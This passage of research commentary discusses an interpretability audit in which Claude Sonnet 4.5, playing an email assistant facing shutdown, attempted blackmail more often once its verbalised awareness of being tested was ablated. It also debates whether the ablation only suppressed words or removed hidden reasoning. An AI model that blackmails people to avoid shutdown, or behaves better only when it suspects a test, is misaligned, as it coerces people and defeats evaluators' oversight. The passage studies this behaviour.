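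In another audit, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that Claude had recognised a test. The researchers ablated these and related words and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13.

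Nanda raises the familiar objection that the ablation may only have stopped Claude from writing these words. What a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next, so not writing the word "test" could change Claude's later choices regardless of what the earlier activations contained.

The figures offer some evidence against this as the whole explanation. In about 52 of the 180 untouched runs, Claude didn't mention a test, yet it never attempted blackmail. If staying silent about the test were enough to produce the 7% rate seen after the ablation, 52 runs would have only about a 2% chance of containing no attempts. However, those runs may differ from the others in other ways, since Claude mentioned tests more often on some prompts than on others.

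A direct control would be to forbid Claude to write the same words while leaving its activations alone. If blackmail became as common as it did under the ablation, the missing words would be enough to explain the result. If it stayed near zero, the ablation must have removed something that Claude was using without writing it.
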